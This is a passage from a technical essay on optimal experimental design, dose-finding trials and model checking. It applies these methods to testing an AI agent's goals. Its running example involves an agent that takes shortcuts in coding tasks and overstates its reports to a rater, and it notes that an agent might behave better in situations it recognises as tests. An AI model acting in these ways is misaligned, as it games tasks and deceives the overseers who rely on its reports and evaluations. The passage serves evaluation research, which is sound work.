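The averaged EDI and R-I require the least from an investigator who can't think of C. The investigator can specify a range of possible shortcut rates, or sample deployment situations, without a theory of the agent's goals.

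## Criteria that combine discrimination with detection of misfit

An investigator usually wants the same series of tests both to separate the candidates and to detect an error they share, but expected information gain (EIG) covers only the first aim and the EDI only the second. Statisticians who plan industrial experiments have worked on this problem since the 1950s, with polynomial curves rather than goals as the candidates.

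### Variance and bias

Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, assumed that every model is somewhat wrong. They wanted an experiment that would bring the fitted curve close to the truth over a region of interest and also have a good chance of revealing that the curve is inadequate. For the first aim, they split the average squared error into variance $V$, from noise in the data, and bias $B$, from terms missing from the model.

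In their simplest case, the experimenter fits a straight line between −1 and 1, but the truth is a parabola. If the tests are symmetric about the center, then in suitable units

$$V = 1+\frac{1}{3c}, \qquad B = s^2\left[\left(c-\tfrac13\right)^2+\tfrac{4}{45}\right],$$

where $c$ is the mean squared distance of the tests from the center and $s$ is the size of the curvature relative to the sampling error. Variance alone favors tests as far apart as possible. Bias is smallest at $c=\tfrac13$, the value for tests spread evenly over the region. Box and Draper calculated the best root mean square distance, $\sqrt c$, for different mixtures of the two errors.

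| Source of error | Best distance from the center |
|---|---|
| Bias only | 0.58 |
| Variance and bias equal | 0.62 |
| Variance four times the bias | 0.72 |
| Variance only | No limit |

Even when variance causes four fifths of the error, the best design is much closer to the best design for bias alone than to the best for variance alone. Box and Draper suggested that an experimenter who has to ignore one of the two might do better to ignore variance. They admitted that their "typical" case, in which bias and variance contribute equally, was imprecise. But $s$ grows with the square root of the number of tests, so collecting more data strengthens their conclusion.

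They also proved that, for polynomials of any degree, bias is smallest when the design's moments (its mean, its spread and so on) match those of a uniform distribution over the region. The equivalent for an investigator testing goals is to make the tests resemble deployment.

A different analysis can achieve much the same thing. *Optimal minimax random designs for weighted least squares estimators* (2021) argues, against Box and Draper, that bias is negligible next to variance if the experimenter uses a consistent weighted estimator. Like importance weights, such an estimator can remove the part of the bias that comes from testing in the wrong proportions, $(c-\tfrac13)^2$. The remaining $\tfrac{4}{45}$ is the error of the best straight line, which no weights can remove.

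The formula for $B$ assumes that the missing term is quadratic. Wiens (2025), in *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias*, instead considers the worst departure of a given size and minimizes a weighted sum of variance and maximum bias. For a straight line on 40 evenly spaced points, putting half the tests at each end gives a variance of 54 and a maximum bias of 20. Spreading the tests evenly raises the variance to 80 but reduces the maximum bias to 1. Wiens proves that choosing a weight is equivalent to minimizing variance under a limit on the bias, so an experimenter can choose the limit and derive the weight.

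Detecting bias is a different aim from reducing it. For a fixed spread $c$, Box and Draper found that the design most sensitive to a parabola puts one test far out on each side and all the others at the center. A test at the center gives no information about the slope of the line, but a parabola's value there differs from the average of its values at the two ends. They advised against going to this extreme because a cubic term could then cause serious bias.

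### Several aims in one score

T-optimality, the standard criterion for separating two models, treats one model as true and selects the tests in which the other, even at its best fit, would have the largest squared error. *Robust Discrimination Designs* describes an earlier sequential version, which takes each new observation where the two fitted curves differ most. In the coding example, the squared difference between A's and B's predictions is 0.64 in type 1, 0.04 in type 2 and 0 in type 3, so T-optimality selects type 1, as EIG does.

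A compound criterion adds other aims. For each aim $i$, the experimenter calculates the design's efficiency $E_i$, which is its performance as a fraction of the best possible for that aim, and combines the efficiencies in a weighted product:

$$E_1^{\kappa_1}\times E_2^{\kappa_2}\times\cdots, \qquad \kappa_1+\kappa_2+\cdots=1.$$

A weighted sum can also combine the aims, but it can favor a design that fails completely at one of them. The product is zero for any such design, as long as that aim has a positive weight.

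### Potential terms

D-optimality, a common criterion for estimating a model's coefficients, minimizes the volume of their joint confidence region. Critics object that it depends too heavily on the assumed model. *Generalized Bayesian D criterion for single-stratum and multistratum designs* (2018) describes a remedy that DuMouchel and Jones proposed in 1994. They divided the terms of a model into primary terms, which the experimenter expects to need, and potential terms, which might also matter. Each potential coefficient gets a normal prior centered on zero, with a standard deviation of $\tau$ times the noise. The design then maximizes

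$$\left|X'X+\frac{K}{\tau^2}\right|,$$

where $X$ contains the values of all the terms in each test, and $K$ is a diagonal matrix with 0 for each primary term and 1 for each potential term.

The prior lets the experimenter consider more terms than there are tests. In an example from SAS's *Bayesian Optimal Design*, seven two-level factors and all their pairwise interactions give 29 terms, but the experimenter can make only 20 runs. Ordinary estimation would be impossible, but a design chosen by the criterion can still estimate the main effects well and give partial information about the interactions.

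Goos, Kobilinsky and colleagues (2005), in *Model-robust and model-sensitive designs*, separated protection against potential terms from the ability to detect them. In the form given by Ruggoo and Vandebroek (2003), in *Two-stage designs robust to model uncertainty*, their criterion minimizes

$$\frac1p\ln\left|(X_1'X_1)^{-1}\right|+\frac{\alpha_2}{q}\ln\left|\left(L+\frac{I}{\tau^2}\right)^{-1}\right|+\frac{\alpha_3}{q}\ln\left|A'A+I\right|$$

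for $p$ primary terms, whose values are in $X_1$, and $q$ potential terms. The expression rewards precise estimates of the primary terms, detection of potential terms and protection from the bias they cause, in that order. The matrix $L$ measures how much of the potential terms' pattern the primary terms cannot imitate, and $A$ measures how far the potential terms distort the primary estimates. If a line's tests are all at −1 and 1, then $x^2$ equals 1 in every test, just like the constant term. $L$ is then zero, and any curvature goes undetected into the estimate of the constant.

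Ruggoo and Vandebroek used the criterion in two stages. In the first, they gave detection a large weight and ignored bias. In the second, they used the first-stage results to calculate a probability for every combination of potential terms, and chose the remaining tests to reduce bias in the more probable models. In their simulations, this produced much less bias than standard designs and kept the variance low.

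An investigator could include a term for an unknown shift in every candidate's predictions when a rater reads only the report. Tests of type 3 would then be informative about the shift, even though A and B agree there. The investigator would have to suspect that the rater matters, but would not have to think of goal C. The prior standard deviation of the shift also matters. Moving the rate of overstated reports from 5% to 60% takes a shift of 3.35 in its log-odds. The investigator would consider a shift that large almost impossible if the standard deviation were 1, but unremarkable if it were 5.

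### Why replication and spread compete

To decide whether a curve fits, an experimenter must know how much results vary by chance. Repeating a test under identical conditions gives an estimate of this variation, called pure error, that is valid whatever the true curve is. Mylona, Gilmour and Goos (2020) conclude in *Optimal Blocked and Split-Plot Designs Ensuring Precise Pure-Error Estimation* that experiments should include repeats, because tests for lack of fit depend on them.

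But every repeat is a test that the experimenter could have run under new conditions. If there are $n$ tests under $t$ distinct conditions, and the model has $p$ coefficients including the constant, then

$$n-p=(n-t)+(t-p).$$

The first term on the right is the number of repeats available for estimating noise, and the second is the number of comparisons available for checking the model's form. With $n$ and $p$ fixed, increasing one term reduces the other.

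Gilmour and Trinca (2012), in *Optimum design of experiments for statistical inference*, included the value of repeats in their design criteria. A 95% confidence interval for a coefficient extends 12.7 standard errors in each direction with one repeat, 2.8 with four, and 2.4 with seven. The criteria penalize wide intervals, so they strongly favor the first few repeats and favor further ones less and less.

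Used alone, such a criterion can leave no way to check the model. *Comparing robustness properties of optimal designs under standard and compound criteria* (Bagmar, Bari and Latif, 2017) used it to plan 16 runs for a model with four coefficients. The best design repeated four conditions four times each. A model with four coefficients can fit four averages exactly, so it would be impossible to tell from these data that the model's form was wrong. Giving the number of distinct conditions a weight of 0.2 changed the design to 12 distinct conditions and four repeats.

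Koutra, Egorova and colleagues (2024), in *MOODE*, compared 12-run designs for four two-level factors. The model contained only main effects, and the potential terms were the two-factor interactions.

| Aim of the design | Distinct conditions | Repeats for estimating noise | Comparisons for checking fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow confidence intervals | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Low error if interactions exist | 12 | 0 | 7 |
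| Compound, with equal weights for these two and lack of fit | 8 | 4 | 3 |

The compound design can estimate the noise and check the model, and the interactions do not bias its estimates of the main effects. In a larger example with 36 runs, each design built for a single aim was 80% efficient or less on at least one other aim. A compound design with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 was at least 89% efficient on all three aims.

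Tests with a yes-or-no outcome have less need of pure error, because the rate determines the noise if the results are independent. They still need some repetition. Suppose type 3 includes ten kinds of report, and the shared prediction that 5% will be overstated is wrong for only one kind, where the true rate is 60%. An investigator with 20 tests could run two of each kind and flag a kind if both reports are overstated, which would find the error 36% of the time. Or they could run ten tests of each of two randomly chosen kinds and flag a kind with at least three overstated reports. This almost always finds the error if the mispredicted kind is one of the two, but the chance of that is only one in five. Both rules have about a 2% chance of a false alarm if the prediction is right for every kind.

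Spreading tests across different kinds is therefore more valuable here, but only up to a point. If the investigator ran only one test of each kind, they would have a 40% chance of seeing at least one overstated report even if the shared prediction were right.

### A guaranteed share for finding misfit

Potential terms protect only against the departures an experimenter lists. Bischoff and Miller (2006), in *Optimal Designs Which Are Efficient for Lack of Fit Tests*, instead guarantee some power against every departure of a given size. The design with the most power against the worst such departure spreads the tests evenly, or in proportion to how serious an error would be at each point. A design has an efficiency of at least $r$ if it gives every part of the region at least $r$ times its share under that spread. The experimenter can place the remaining tests wherever they reveal most about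 the model's coefficients.

For a straight line between −1 and 1, this means spreading a share $r$ of the tests evenly over the interval and dividing the rest between the two ends. With $r=0.2$, the variance of the estimated slope is only 15% higher than if all the tests were at the ends. Without the spread-out tests, the efficiency for detecting misfit would be zero. Classical optimal designs for polynomials often can't detect misfit either, because they use only as many distinct points as the model has coefficients.

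In the coding example, the deployment mix can represent how serious an error is in each type. Drawing a fifth of the tests from this mix and the rest from type 1 produces the same mixture as replacing one EIG test in five with a random test from deployment. Evidence of the hardest-to-detect error then grows a fifth as fast as it would if every test came from the deployment mix. The 60/20/20 split has an efficiency of 0.27, limited by its few type 2 tests. The best split for comparing A with B has an efficiency of zero by this measure because it never includes type 3.

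### Adding misfit to the information gain

An investigator who chooses tests one at a time can combine both aims in a weighted sum:

$$S(x)=(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{EIG}(x)+\lambda\,D\big(v\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $v$ is a vague alternative that predicts a shortcut half the time in every situation, and $P(\cdot\mid x)$ is the average of the candidates' predictions. When belief in A and B is equal, that average is 0.5 in types 1 and 2, so the divergence is zero. In type 3 the average is 0.05, and the divergence is 0.830 nats. Type 1 scores $0.368(1-\lambda)$ and type 3 scores $0.830\lambda$, so the first test switches from type 1 to type 3 when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.31.

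A smaller weight only delays the switch to type 3. As type 1 results favor A, there is less left to learn about A and B, so the weight needed to select type 3 falls.

| Shortcuts minus non-shortcuts in type 1 | Belief in A | Type 3 is next if $\lambda$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.007 |

Any positive weight eventually leads the investigator to choose type 3. The investigator then keeps choosing it forever, because type 3 results change neither the belief in A and B nor the fixed alternative, so every score stays the same.

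One solution is to plan all the tests together and maximize a weighted product of two efficiencies, one for discrimination and one for detecting misfit. Discrimination can be measured by the average divergence between A's and B's predictions, and sensitivity to misfit by the average divergence of the vague alternative from their combined prediction. When A and B are believed equally likely, only type 1 tests are much use for discrimination and only type 3 tests for detecting misfit, so the two efficiencies are the shares of tests in types 1 and 3. If discrimination has weight $\kappa$, the product is largest when a share $\kappa$ of the tests is in type 1 and the rest are in type 3. A weight of 0.8 means 80 type 1 tests and 20 type 3 tests out of 100. An investigator may find it easier to decide how many tests to spare for detecting misfit than to choose a weight directly.

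Another solution is to add the vague alternative to the list as a third candidate and use ordinary EIG. When $\lambda$ is small, it is then roughly the prior probability that neither A nor B is right. Suppose this probability is 5% and the first three type 1 tests all produce shortcuts. Belief in the vague candidate falls to 1.8%, but type 3 now has the highest EIG, so the investigator runs it next. One overstated report would raise belief in the vague candidate to 15%, and a second would raise it to 64%. If the reports were accurate, that belief would fall and the investigator would eventually return to type 1. The vague candidate gives the investigator a reason to test where A and B agree, although it doesn't identify a goal.

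Either version of the score can fail if the alternative is badly chosen. For choosing the first test, an alternative that predicts 0.5 everywhere works about as well as one that matches C's actual behavior, which would make the weighted sum select type 3 at any weight above 0.32. But if the investigator expects any unknown goal to produce only slightly more overstated reports than A and B, and lowers the alternative's prediction in type 3 to 0.1, the weight would have to exceed 0.95 for the first test to be type 3. With any smaller weight, the investigator would never run a type 3 test, because the alternative's prediction differs from A's far more in type 1 than in type 3.

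If A and B both predicted a shortcut half the time in a situation where the agent always took it, the EIG and the divergence would both be zero, even though the test would expose the misfit. Averaging the divergence over every possible shortcut rate, as in the EDI, would give that test a positive score.

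## Dose finding: an adaptive design that can succeed with a wrong model

For some questions, adaptive testing can find the right answer with a wrong model. The best-studied case is the phase I cancer trial, which gives a new drug to about 10 to 40 patients to find the maximum tolerated dose, meaning the dose whose rate of serious side effects is closest to a target, often 20%, 25% or 33%. In 1990, O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed an adaptive design for such trials, the continual reassessment method (CRM). Its users don't expect its model to describe every dose correctly, but under known conditions it still finds the maximum tolerated dose.

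### Refitting the curve after every patient

O'Quigley and Conaway (2010), in *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs*, describe how the method works. The statistician guesses a toxicity rate $\alpha_i$ for each dose $i$ and assumes that the true rates are

$$\psi(i,a)=\alpha_i^{\,a}$$

for a single unknown number $a$. Values of $a$ above 1 make every dose safer than the guess, and values below 1 make every dose more toxic. After each patient, the statistician re-estimates $a$ from all the results so far. The next patient gets the dose whose fitted rate is closest to the target, because doctors owe each patient the treatment that currently looks best.

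In the following invented trial, the target is 25%, so dose 4 is the right answer.

| Dose | Initial guess | True rate | Fitted rate in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| 2 | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| 3 | 25% | 8% | 12% |
| 4 | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 55% | 65% | 40% |

The true rates barely rise over the first three doses and then climb steeply, a shape that no value of $a$ can produce. The statistician uses maximum likelihood, which can't estimate $a$ until some patients have had a toxic reaction and others have not. The trial therefore starts by raising the dose one level with each new patient. The first three patients have no toxic reaction, but the fourth does, and from then on the statistician uses the model to choose each dose.

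| Patient | Dose | Toxic reaction | Fitted rate, dose 3 | Fitted rate, dose 4 | Fitted rate, dose 5 | Next dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | yes | 25% | 40% | 55% | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | no | 19% | 33% | 49% | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | no | 15% | 29% | 44% | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | no | 11% | 24% | 39% | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | no | 9% | 20% | 35% | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | no | 7% | 17% | 32% | 5 |
| 10 | 5 | yes | 11% | 24% | 39% | 4 |

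Three good results in a row make dose 4 look too mild, so patient 10 gets dose 5. That patient has a toxic reaction, and the trial returns to dose 4. As results accumulate there, $a$ approaches 1.51, where the fitted curve matches the dose's true toxicity rate of 25%. The curve is still far too low at dose 5, but dose 4 remains the recommended dose.

O'Quigley and Conaway report a similar simulated trial with 16 patients, six doses and a target rate of 20%. It ended at the right dose, where the estimated rate was 21% and the true rate was 22%. But the same fitted curve gives a rate of about 15% at the lowest dose, where the true rate was 3%.

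### Conditions for reaching the right dose

For each dose $i$, the model gives the true rate $R_i$ at some value $a_i$, so $\alpha_i^{a_i}=R_i$. If the trial tested only that dose, the estimate of $a$ would converge to $a_i$, the best-fitting value for those tests. In the example, these values lead to the following recommendations.

| Dose tested | Value of $a$ that matches its true rate | Dose the model would then recommend |
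|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.82 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.51 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 2 |

In 1996, Shen and O'Quigley proved that the method converges to the right dose $r$ if every $a_i$ lies in the set

$$S=\{a:\ |\alpha_r^{\,a}-\theta|<|\alpha_i^{\,a}-\theta|\ \text{ for all } i\neq r\},$$

where $\theta$ is the target, the true rates rise with dose, and the model meets some technical requirements. In other words, long testing at any one dose would have to make the model recommend the right dose. This is sufficient because the estimate from a mixture of doses eventually lies between the smallest and largest $a_i$. Since $S$ is an interval, the estimate must then be in $S$ too, whatever the mixture.

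The example fails this condition, because results from dose 1 alone would lead to dose 3, and results from dose 5 alone would lead to dose 2. It does satisfy a weaker condition that Cheung and Chappell proposed in 2002. As Chen and Mozgunov (2024) state it in *Design specification of Partial Ordering Continual Reassessment Method based on consistency conditions*, the model must recommend a higher dose than the one tested when the results come from any dose below the right one, a lower dose when they come from any dose above it, and the right dose when they come from that dose.

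Cheung and Chappell also devised a way to check how far wrong the final choice could be, which Cheung (2010) reviews in *Stochastic Approximation and Modern Model-Based Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*. They calculate an "indifference interval", a range of toxicity rates around the target within which the trial eventually stays. In the example, the trial can settle on dose 2, 3 or 4 only if that dose's true rate is between about 18% and 32%. If dose 3 had a true rate of 20% instead of 8%, the trial could stay there forever although dose 4 would be exactly on target, but the error would be only five percentage points. Statisticians can narrow the interval by choosing different initial guesses.

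This interval is often the most the method can guarantee. In *Small-Sample Behavior of Novel Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, Oron and Hoff (2012) report that most randomly generated toxicity curves in an earlier study did not meet the conditions for converging to the right dose. They also note Azriel's 2012 proof that the method converges to the interval under the conditions used to calibrate it.

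### Why the wrong model does so little harm

The continual reassessment method (CRM) can work with a wrong model because it gives patients the dose it would currently recommend, so the model has to be right only at that dose. If the dose is too toxic or too mild, the new results shift the curve and change the recommendation. Otherwise, further results fit the curve more closely to the true rate at that dose. In the coding example, by contrast, expected information gain (EIG) chooses type 1 for every test because the candidates disagree most there, although type 1 is rare in deployment.

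A more flexible model would not necessarily help. O'Quigley and Conaway point out that once all patients get the same dose, the results can determine only one number, the toxicity rate at that dose. Infinitely many two-parameter curves fit that rate, so the parameter estimates can become unstable. To fit a second parameter, the trial would have to keep testing at least two doses.

Dropping the curve can be worse. Cheung gives an example with a target toxicity rate of 20%, in which the statistician estimates each dose's rate separately and assumes only that rates don't fall as the dose rises. Neither of two patients has a toxic reaction at dose 1, but one of the next two does at dose 2. The estimate for dose 2 is 50%, so the trial returns to dose 1. Good results there can't lower the estimate for dose 2, however many there are, so the trial never tries dose 2 again. If the true rate at dose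 2 is 20%, the trial has at least a 36% chance of getting stuck below it. With the CRM's curve, good results at dose 1 also lower the fitted rate at dose 2, so the trial can return to dose 2.

### No guarantee for every curve

A design is consistent if its chosen dose is eventually certain to be right as the number of patients grows. Azriel, Mandel and Rinott (2010), in *The Treatment Versus Experimentation Dilemma in Dose-finding Studies*, proved that a design cannot be consistent for every rising toxicity curve if it always gives the next patient the dose that currently looks best.

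The proof compares two cases in which the true toxicity rates differ at only one dose. Suppose the target is 25% and dose 2 has a toxicity rate of 20%. Dose 3 has a rate of 40% in one case, so dose 2 is the right choice, and 26% in the other, so dose 3 is. A consistent design must eventually settle on dose 2 in the 40% case. The finite series of results that led it to settle could also have occurred in the 26% case. If they do, the design tests only dose 2 from then on, where the two cases are identical, so it has some chance of staying at the wrong dose forever. For the same reason, an investigator who tests only in type 1 can't tell A from C.

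As a remedy, Azriel and colleagues propose to keep testing two doses, the ones whose estimated rates lie just below and just above the target. Designs of this kind are consistent for every rising curve. One version chooses between the two doses at random, and its probability of giving the best dose approaches 1 but never reaches it. In simulated trials of 50 patients on a nearly flat curve, a design that split patients equally between the two doses found the right one 34% of the time, compared with 27% for the CRM. On a steeper curve, the difference was less than three percentage points for both targets they tried.

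Always choosing the dose that looks best can fail even when the model is correct. *Best Intention Designs in Dose–finding Studies* (Fedorov, Flournoy and colleagues, 2011) simulated a search for the dose with a given average response, using the correct straight-line model with an unknown slope and intercept. The search got stuck at the end of the dose range in about 2% of runs, and increasing the number of patients from 100 to 400 hardly changed this. When the aim was to find the peak of a quadratic curve, 11% of runs got stuck. Starting the straight-line search with eight patients instead of two prevented the problem.

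### Early agreement in small trials

Phase I trials have too few patients for convergence to be very reassuring. Oron and Hoff compared the CRM with an "up-and-down" design, which treats two patients at a time, moves up one dose if neither has a toxic reaction and otherwise moves down. With 32 simulated patients and six doses, the CRM found the right dose in 29% to 68% of runs, depending on the true curve, and the up-and-down design in 45% to 63%. When they generated the curves at random, the two designs' success rates differed by at most two percentage points.

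The CRM treated more patients at the right dose on average, but the number varied greatly between runs. Much of this variation came from the order in which patients arrived. When Oron and Hoff reused one set of 32 simulated patients in different random orders, the results varied about as much as with new patients.

They also reported that CRM runs that settled early were no more likely to have found the right dose. About half of the runs had settled by the halfway point, meaning they had given the same dose to five consecutive pairs of patients, and at least 80% had by the three-quarter point. A stable recommendation may only mean that each new result has become too small a part of the data to change it.

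Mozgunov and Jaki (2018), in *Improving Safety of the Continual Reassessment Method via a Modified Allocation Rule*, criticize the CRM for ignoring how uncertain its estimates are. If the target toxicity rate is 30%, the CRM treats doses with estimated rates of 20% and 40% as equally good, although the higher dose puts the patient at more risk. Their proposed rule accounts for the uncertainty and penalizes overly toxic doses more than overly mild ones. In their simulations, it found the right dose as often as the CRM on average, with fewer toxic reactions.

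### Combinations of drugs

When a trial combines two drugs, the doctors no longer know how all the dose combinations rank by toxicity. A high dose of one drug with a low dose of the other may be more or less toxic than the reverse. Chen and Mozgunov studied an extension of the CRM in which the statistician lists several possible orderings, fits the curve under each and uses the ordering that best matches the results. With three doses of each drug, there are 42 possible orderings, and a common recommendation is to list only six.

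They found that this list can make the design inconsistent. To avoid this, the list needs an ordering that puts exactly the right combinations below the target, though their order within that group can be wrong. None of the six recommended orderings meets this condition when the target is the middle combination and certain others are less toxic. In one such case, with 60 patients, the design chose the right combination in 15% of simulated trials with the recommended orderings and in 26% with six orderings chosen to meet the condition. Averaged over nine cases, the rate rose only from 30% to 31%.

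Including all 42 orderings wasn't enough either. With one set of initial guesses, the success rate leveled off at 65% to 75% in four of the nine cases as the number of patients grew. Better initial guesses fixed this given enough patients, but slightly reduced average accuracy at 60 patients.

### A threshold compared with a whole goal

These results come from research on patients and doses, so applying them to an AI agent is an inference. They best match a question about a single threshold, such as the level of temptation at which an agent violates its instructions 1% of the time. *Up-and-Down and the Percentile-Finding Problem* (Oron, 2007) treats drug tolerance and sensory thresholds as versions of one problem, in which the researcher wants a single point on a curve rather than the whole curve. An investigator could rank situations by how much the agent would gain from a violation, fit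 a simple curve after each test, and run the next test at the level where the fitted rate is closest to 1%. This could work even if the curve were wrong at other levels and the investigator did not know whether the agent's goal is A, B or C.

Unlike a doctor, such an investigator could keep testing the levels on both sides of the threshold, as Azriel and colleagues recommend, because a simulated environment has no patients who must receive the treatment that looks best.

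An investigator with a 1% target would need about 33 times as many tests as one with a 25% target to estimate the violation rate with the same relative precision. The design's guarantees also require the violation rate to rise with temptation. If the agent recognized extreme temptations as tests and behaved better in them, the rate would rise and then fall, and the guarantees would no longer apply.

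Unlike finding a dose, identifying a whole goal requires tests in more than one type of situation. After enough type 1 tests, the investigator settles on A, which matches the agent's behavior there exactly, just as the fitted curve matches the true rate at dose 4. The doctor can ignore the curve's error at dose 5 because no patient will receive that dose, but types 2 and 3 make up 95% of deployment, so A's errors there matter.

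An investigator could instead search for a separate threshold in each type of situation. Each search could succeed even if the assumed curve were wrong, but a threshold found in type 1 would give no information about type 3. More types would require more searches, and the investigator would still have to think of type 3 before searching there.

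## Telling whether any candidate fits

Bayes' rule shows which candidate is ahead, but not whether that candidate predicts well. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives the example of a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant. The inspector assumes that a careful kitchen infects 1% of its dishes with salmonella and a careless one 20%. All five dishes test positive. This multiplies the odds that the kitchen is careless by 3.2 million, but even a careless kitchen would produce five infected dishes only about three times in 10,000, so the inspector starts to suspect that the test strips were contaminated.

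In the coding example, A's lead over B would likewise stay the same if three of five type 3 tests produced overstated reports, even though both candidates predicted those results badly.

### Predictive checks

The statistician George Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, split a model into two factors:

$$P(g,y)=P(g\mid y)\,P(y).$$

The first factor is the updated belief, which is used for estimation. The second is the probability of the data under the model as a whole, which is used to criticize the model. This probability is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, and it cancels when an investigator compares A with B. To criticize the model, the investigator calculates the probability, under the model, of a result at least as improbable as the one observed.

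In type 3, A and B both predict a rate of 5%, so under either candidate the probability of three or more overstated reports in five tests is

$$10(0.05)^3(0.95)^2+5(0.05)^4(0.95)+(0.05)^5\approx 0.0012.$$

The same check finds no evidence against A when the agent takes nine shortcuts in ten type 1 tests, and running a thousand type 1 tests would not help.

The check has to use a summary of the results, such as the number of shortcuts, because every long sequence of results is improbable. Under A, any particular sequence of 100 type 1 results with 90 shortcuts has a probability of about $8\times10^{-15}$, even though A predicts 90 shortcuts.

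Box (1982), in *Ecumenism in Statistics*, described scientific work as alternating between estimation and criticism. He thought Bayesian methods completely solved the problem of estimation and could help rank models, but could not do the most essential part of criticism. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, say that conclusions from the posterior are appropriate only after predictive checks have failed to discredit the model.

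Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, also wanted Bayesians to calculate how often results would occur. The posterior predictive check grew out of this work. In this check, the investigator draws a candidate according to current belief, simulates a new set of results from it, and repeats this many times to see whether the real results look unusual. According to the documentation for the statistical software Stan, this differs from a prior predictive check only in that the simulation uses the observed data.

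Some Bayesians object that this uses the data twice, once to fit the model and once to check it, so the check has little power to detect misfit. Suppose a candidate has an adjustable rate of overstated reports, with every value equally likely at first. After three overstated reports in five tests, the refitted candidate gives a 61% chance of at least three in the next five, so the observed three do not look unusual. *Gelman at the PSA* (2016), which presents the statistician Andrew Gelman's views, replies that such a check only concerns an aspect of the data that the model fits almost automatically.

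The investigator can also use one part of the information for estimation and the other to check the model, a principle that *All Models Are False* quotes from the statistician David Cox. In a series of yes-or-no trials, the number of successes is enough to estimate the rate. If the model is right, every order of those successes is equally likely, so the investigator can use the order to check the model. If an agent took shortcuts in only the last ten of 20 identical tests, the total would fit a rate of 50%. But the chance of that order would be 1 in 184,756 if the model were right, so the agent's behavior probably changed during testing.

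The objection is weak against checks of A and B. Both A and B are fully specified, so the investigator has no rate to adjust to make them fit the overstated reports.

### Residuals when earlier results decide the next test

Adaptive testing can distort ordinary summary statistics. Suppose an investigator tests each kind of report once, and runs a second test only if the first report is accurate. If 5% of reports are truly overstated, the observed share for each kind averages 7.4%, because the investigator stops testing a kind whenever its first report is overstated.

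The investigator can avoid this by recording the candidate's prediction before each test. Let $q_t=P(\text{shortcut}\mid g,x_t)$ be the recorded probability, and let $y_t$ be 1 if the agent takes the shortcut and 0 otherwise. The residual is $r_t=y_t-q_t$. If $g$ is true, then

$$E[r_t\mid \text{earlier results},\,x_t]=P(\text{shortcut}\mid g,x_t)-q_t=0.$$

A true candidate gives the right probability for the outcome of each test $x_t$, even if the investigator chose that test based on earlier results. Its residuals therefore average zero under any rule for choosing tests, including expected information gain (EIG). The variance of their sum is the expected value of $\sum_t q_t(1-q_t)$. In the example with repeated reports, the residuals average zero although the observed shares do not.

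This works only if the investigator includes every test and chooses each one without knowing what the agent is about to do. The candidate must also predict any effect of earlier tests on later behavior.

After ten type 1 tests with nine shortcuts, the residuals for A sum to zero. After five type 3 tests with three overstated reports, they sum to 2.75, which is 5.6 standard deviations. If the investigator pools those five tests with 100 type 1 tests that went as A predicted, the same 2.75 is only 0.9 standard deviations. The more type 1 tests EIG selects, the harder it is to detect the error in type 3 from the pooled residuals.

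Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. B and C have the same shortcut rate on the deployment mix, so if the investigator drew tests at random from deployment, B's residuals would average zero, even though they average 0.8 in type 1, −0.2 in type 2 and 0.55 in type 3. The investigator should therefore check each type separately and allow for the number of checks. With three types, multiplying 0.0012 by three gives about 0.0035, which is still strong evidence against both candidates.

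Checking after every test creates another problem. An investigator who stops at the first result beyond two standard deviations will eventually reject even a true candidate if they test for long enough. To avoid this, they can compare the candidate with an alternative $v$ whose predictions they also record in advance, and keep a running product:

$$M_n=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{v(y_t\mid x_t)}{P(y_t\mid g,x_t)}.$$

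If $g$ is true, each factor averages 1, and the chance that the product ever reaches $K$ is at most $1/K$. If $v$ predicts 0.5 in type 3, each overstated report multiplies the product by 10 and each accurate one by 0.53. Three overstated reports in five tests bring the product to 277, and the chance of it ever getting that high is at most 0.4% if $g$ is true.

A large enough experiment will reject almost any candidate, so the size of the error matters too. If an agent took 850 shortcuts in 1,000 type 1 tests, A's prediction of 900 would be off by more than five standard deviations, but its log score would be only 0.012 nats per test worse than that of a prediction of 850. In type 3, five tests are too few to measure the error precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of overstated reports runs from 15% to 95%, but even the lower end is well above the predicted 5%.

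### Adding "none of these" to the list

If $v$ were on the list, the results would multiply its odds against $g$ by the running product. Adding a vague alternative to the list as a catch-all hypothesis, meaning "none of these", therefore makes the check part of Bayesian updating. Suppose the catch-all again predicts a shortcut half the time in every situation and starts with a probability of 10%, while A and B start with 45% each.

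Type 1 results count against the catch-all, but they also decide between A and B. The table shows what happens if every type 1 test produces a shortcut.

| Type 1 tests so far | Belief in "none of these" | EIG of a type 1 test | EIG of a type 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.331 | 0.066 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.155 | 0.066 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 0.046 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 0.020 | 0.028 |

After three tests, type 3 has the highest EIG, as it did when the vague alternative started at 5%. A is now nearly certain, so a test's EIG is roughly proportional to the divergence of A's prediction from the catch-all's, which is 0.51 nats for type 1 and 0.83 nats for type 3. If three of the next five type 3 tests produce overstated reports, the catch-all's probability rises from 3.7% to 91%.

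The switch to type 3 tests depends on how often the catch-all predicts overstated reports in them. With its type 1 prediction fixed at 0.5, the catch-all must predict more than about 38%. Otherwise, type 1 tests keep the higher EIG as belief in A approaches certainty. If the catch-all predicts 5%, as A and B do, type 3 tests have no EIG.

The catch-all's predictions also determine how the results change belief. In the next table, the agent takes shortcuts in nine of ten type 1 tests and then overstates its reports in three of five type 3 tests. Every version of the catch-all starts at 10%.

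| What the catch-all predicts | Belief in it after the type 1 tests | After the type 3 tests as well |
|---|---|---|
| 50% in every type | 0.6% | 61% |
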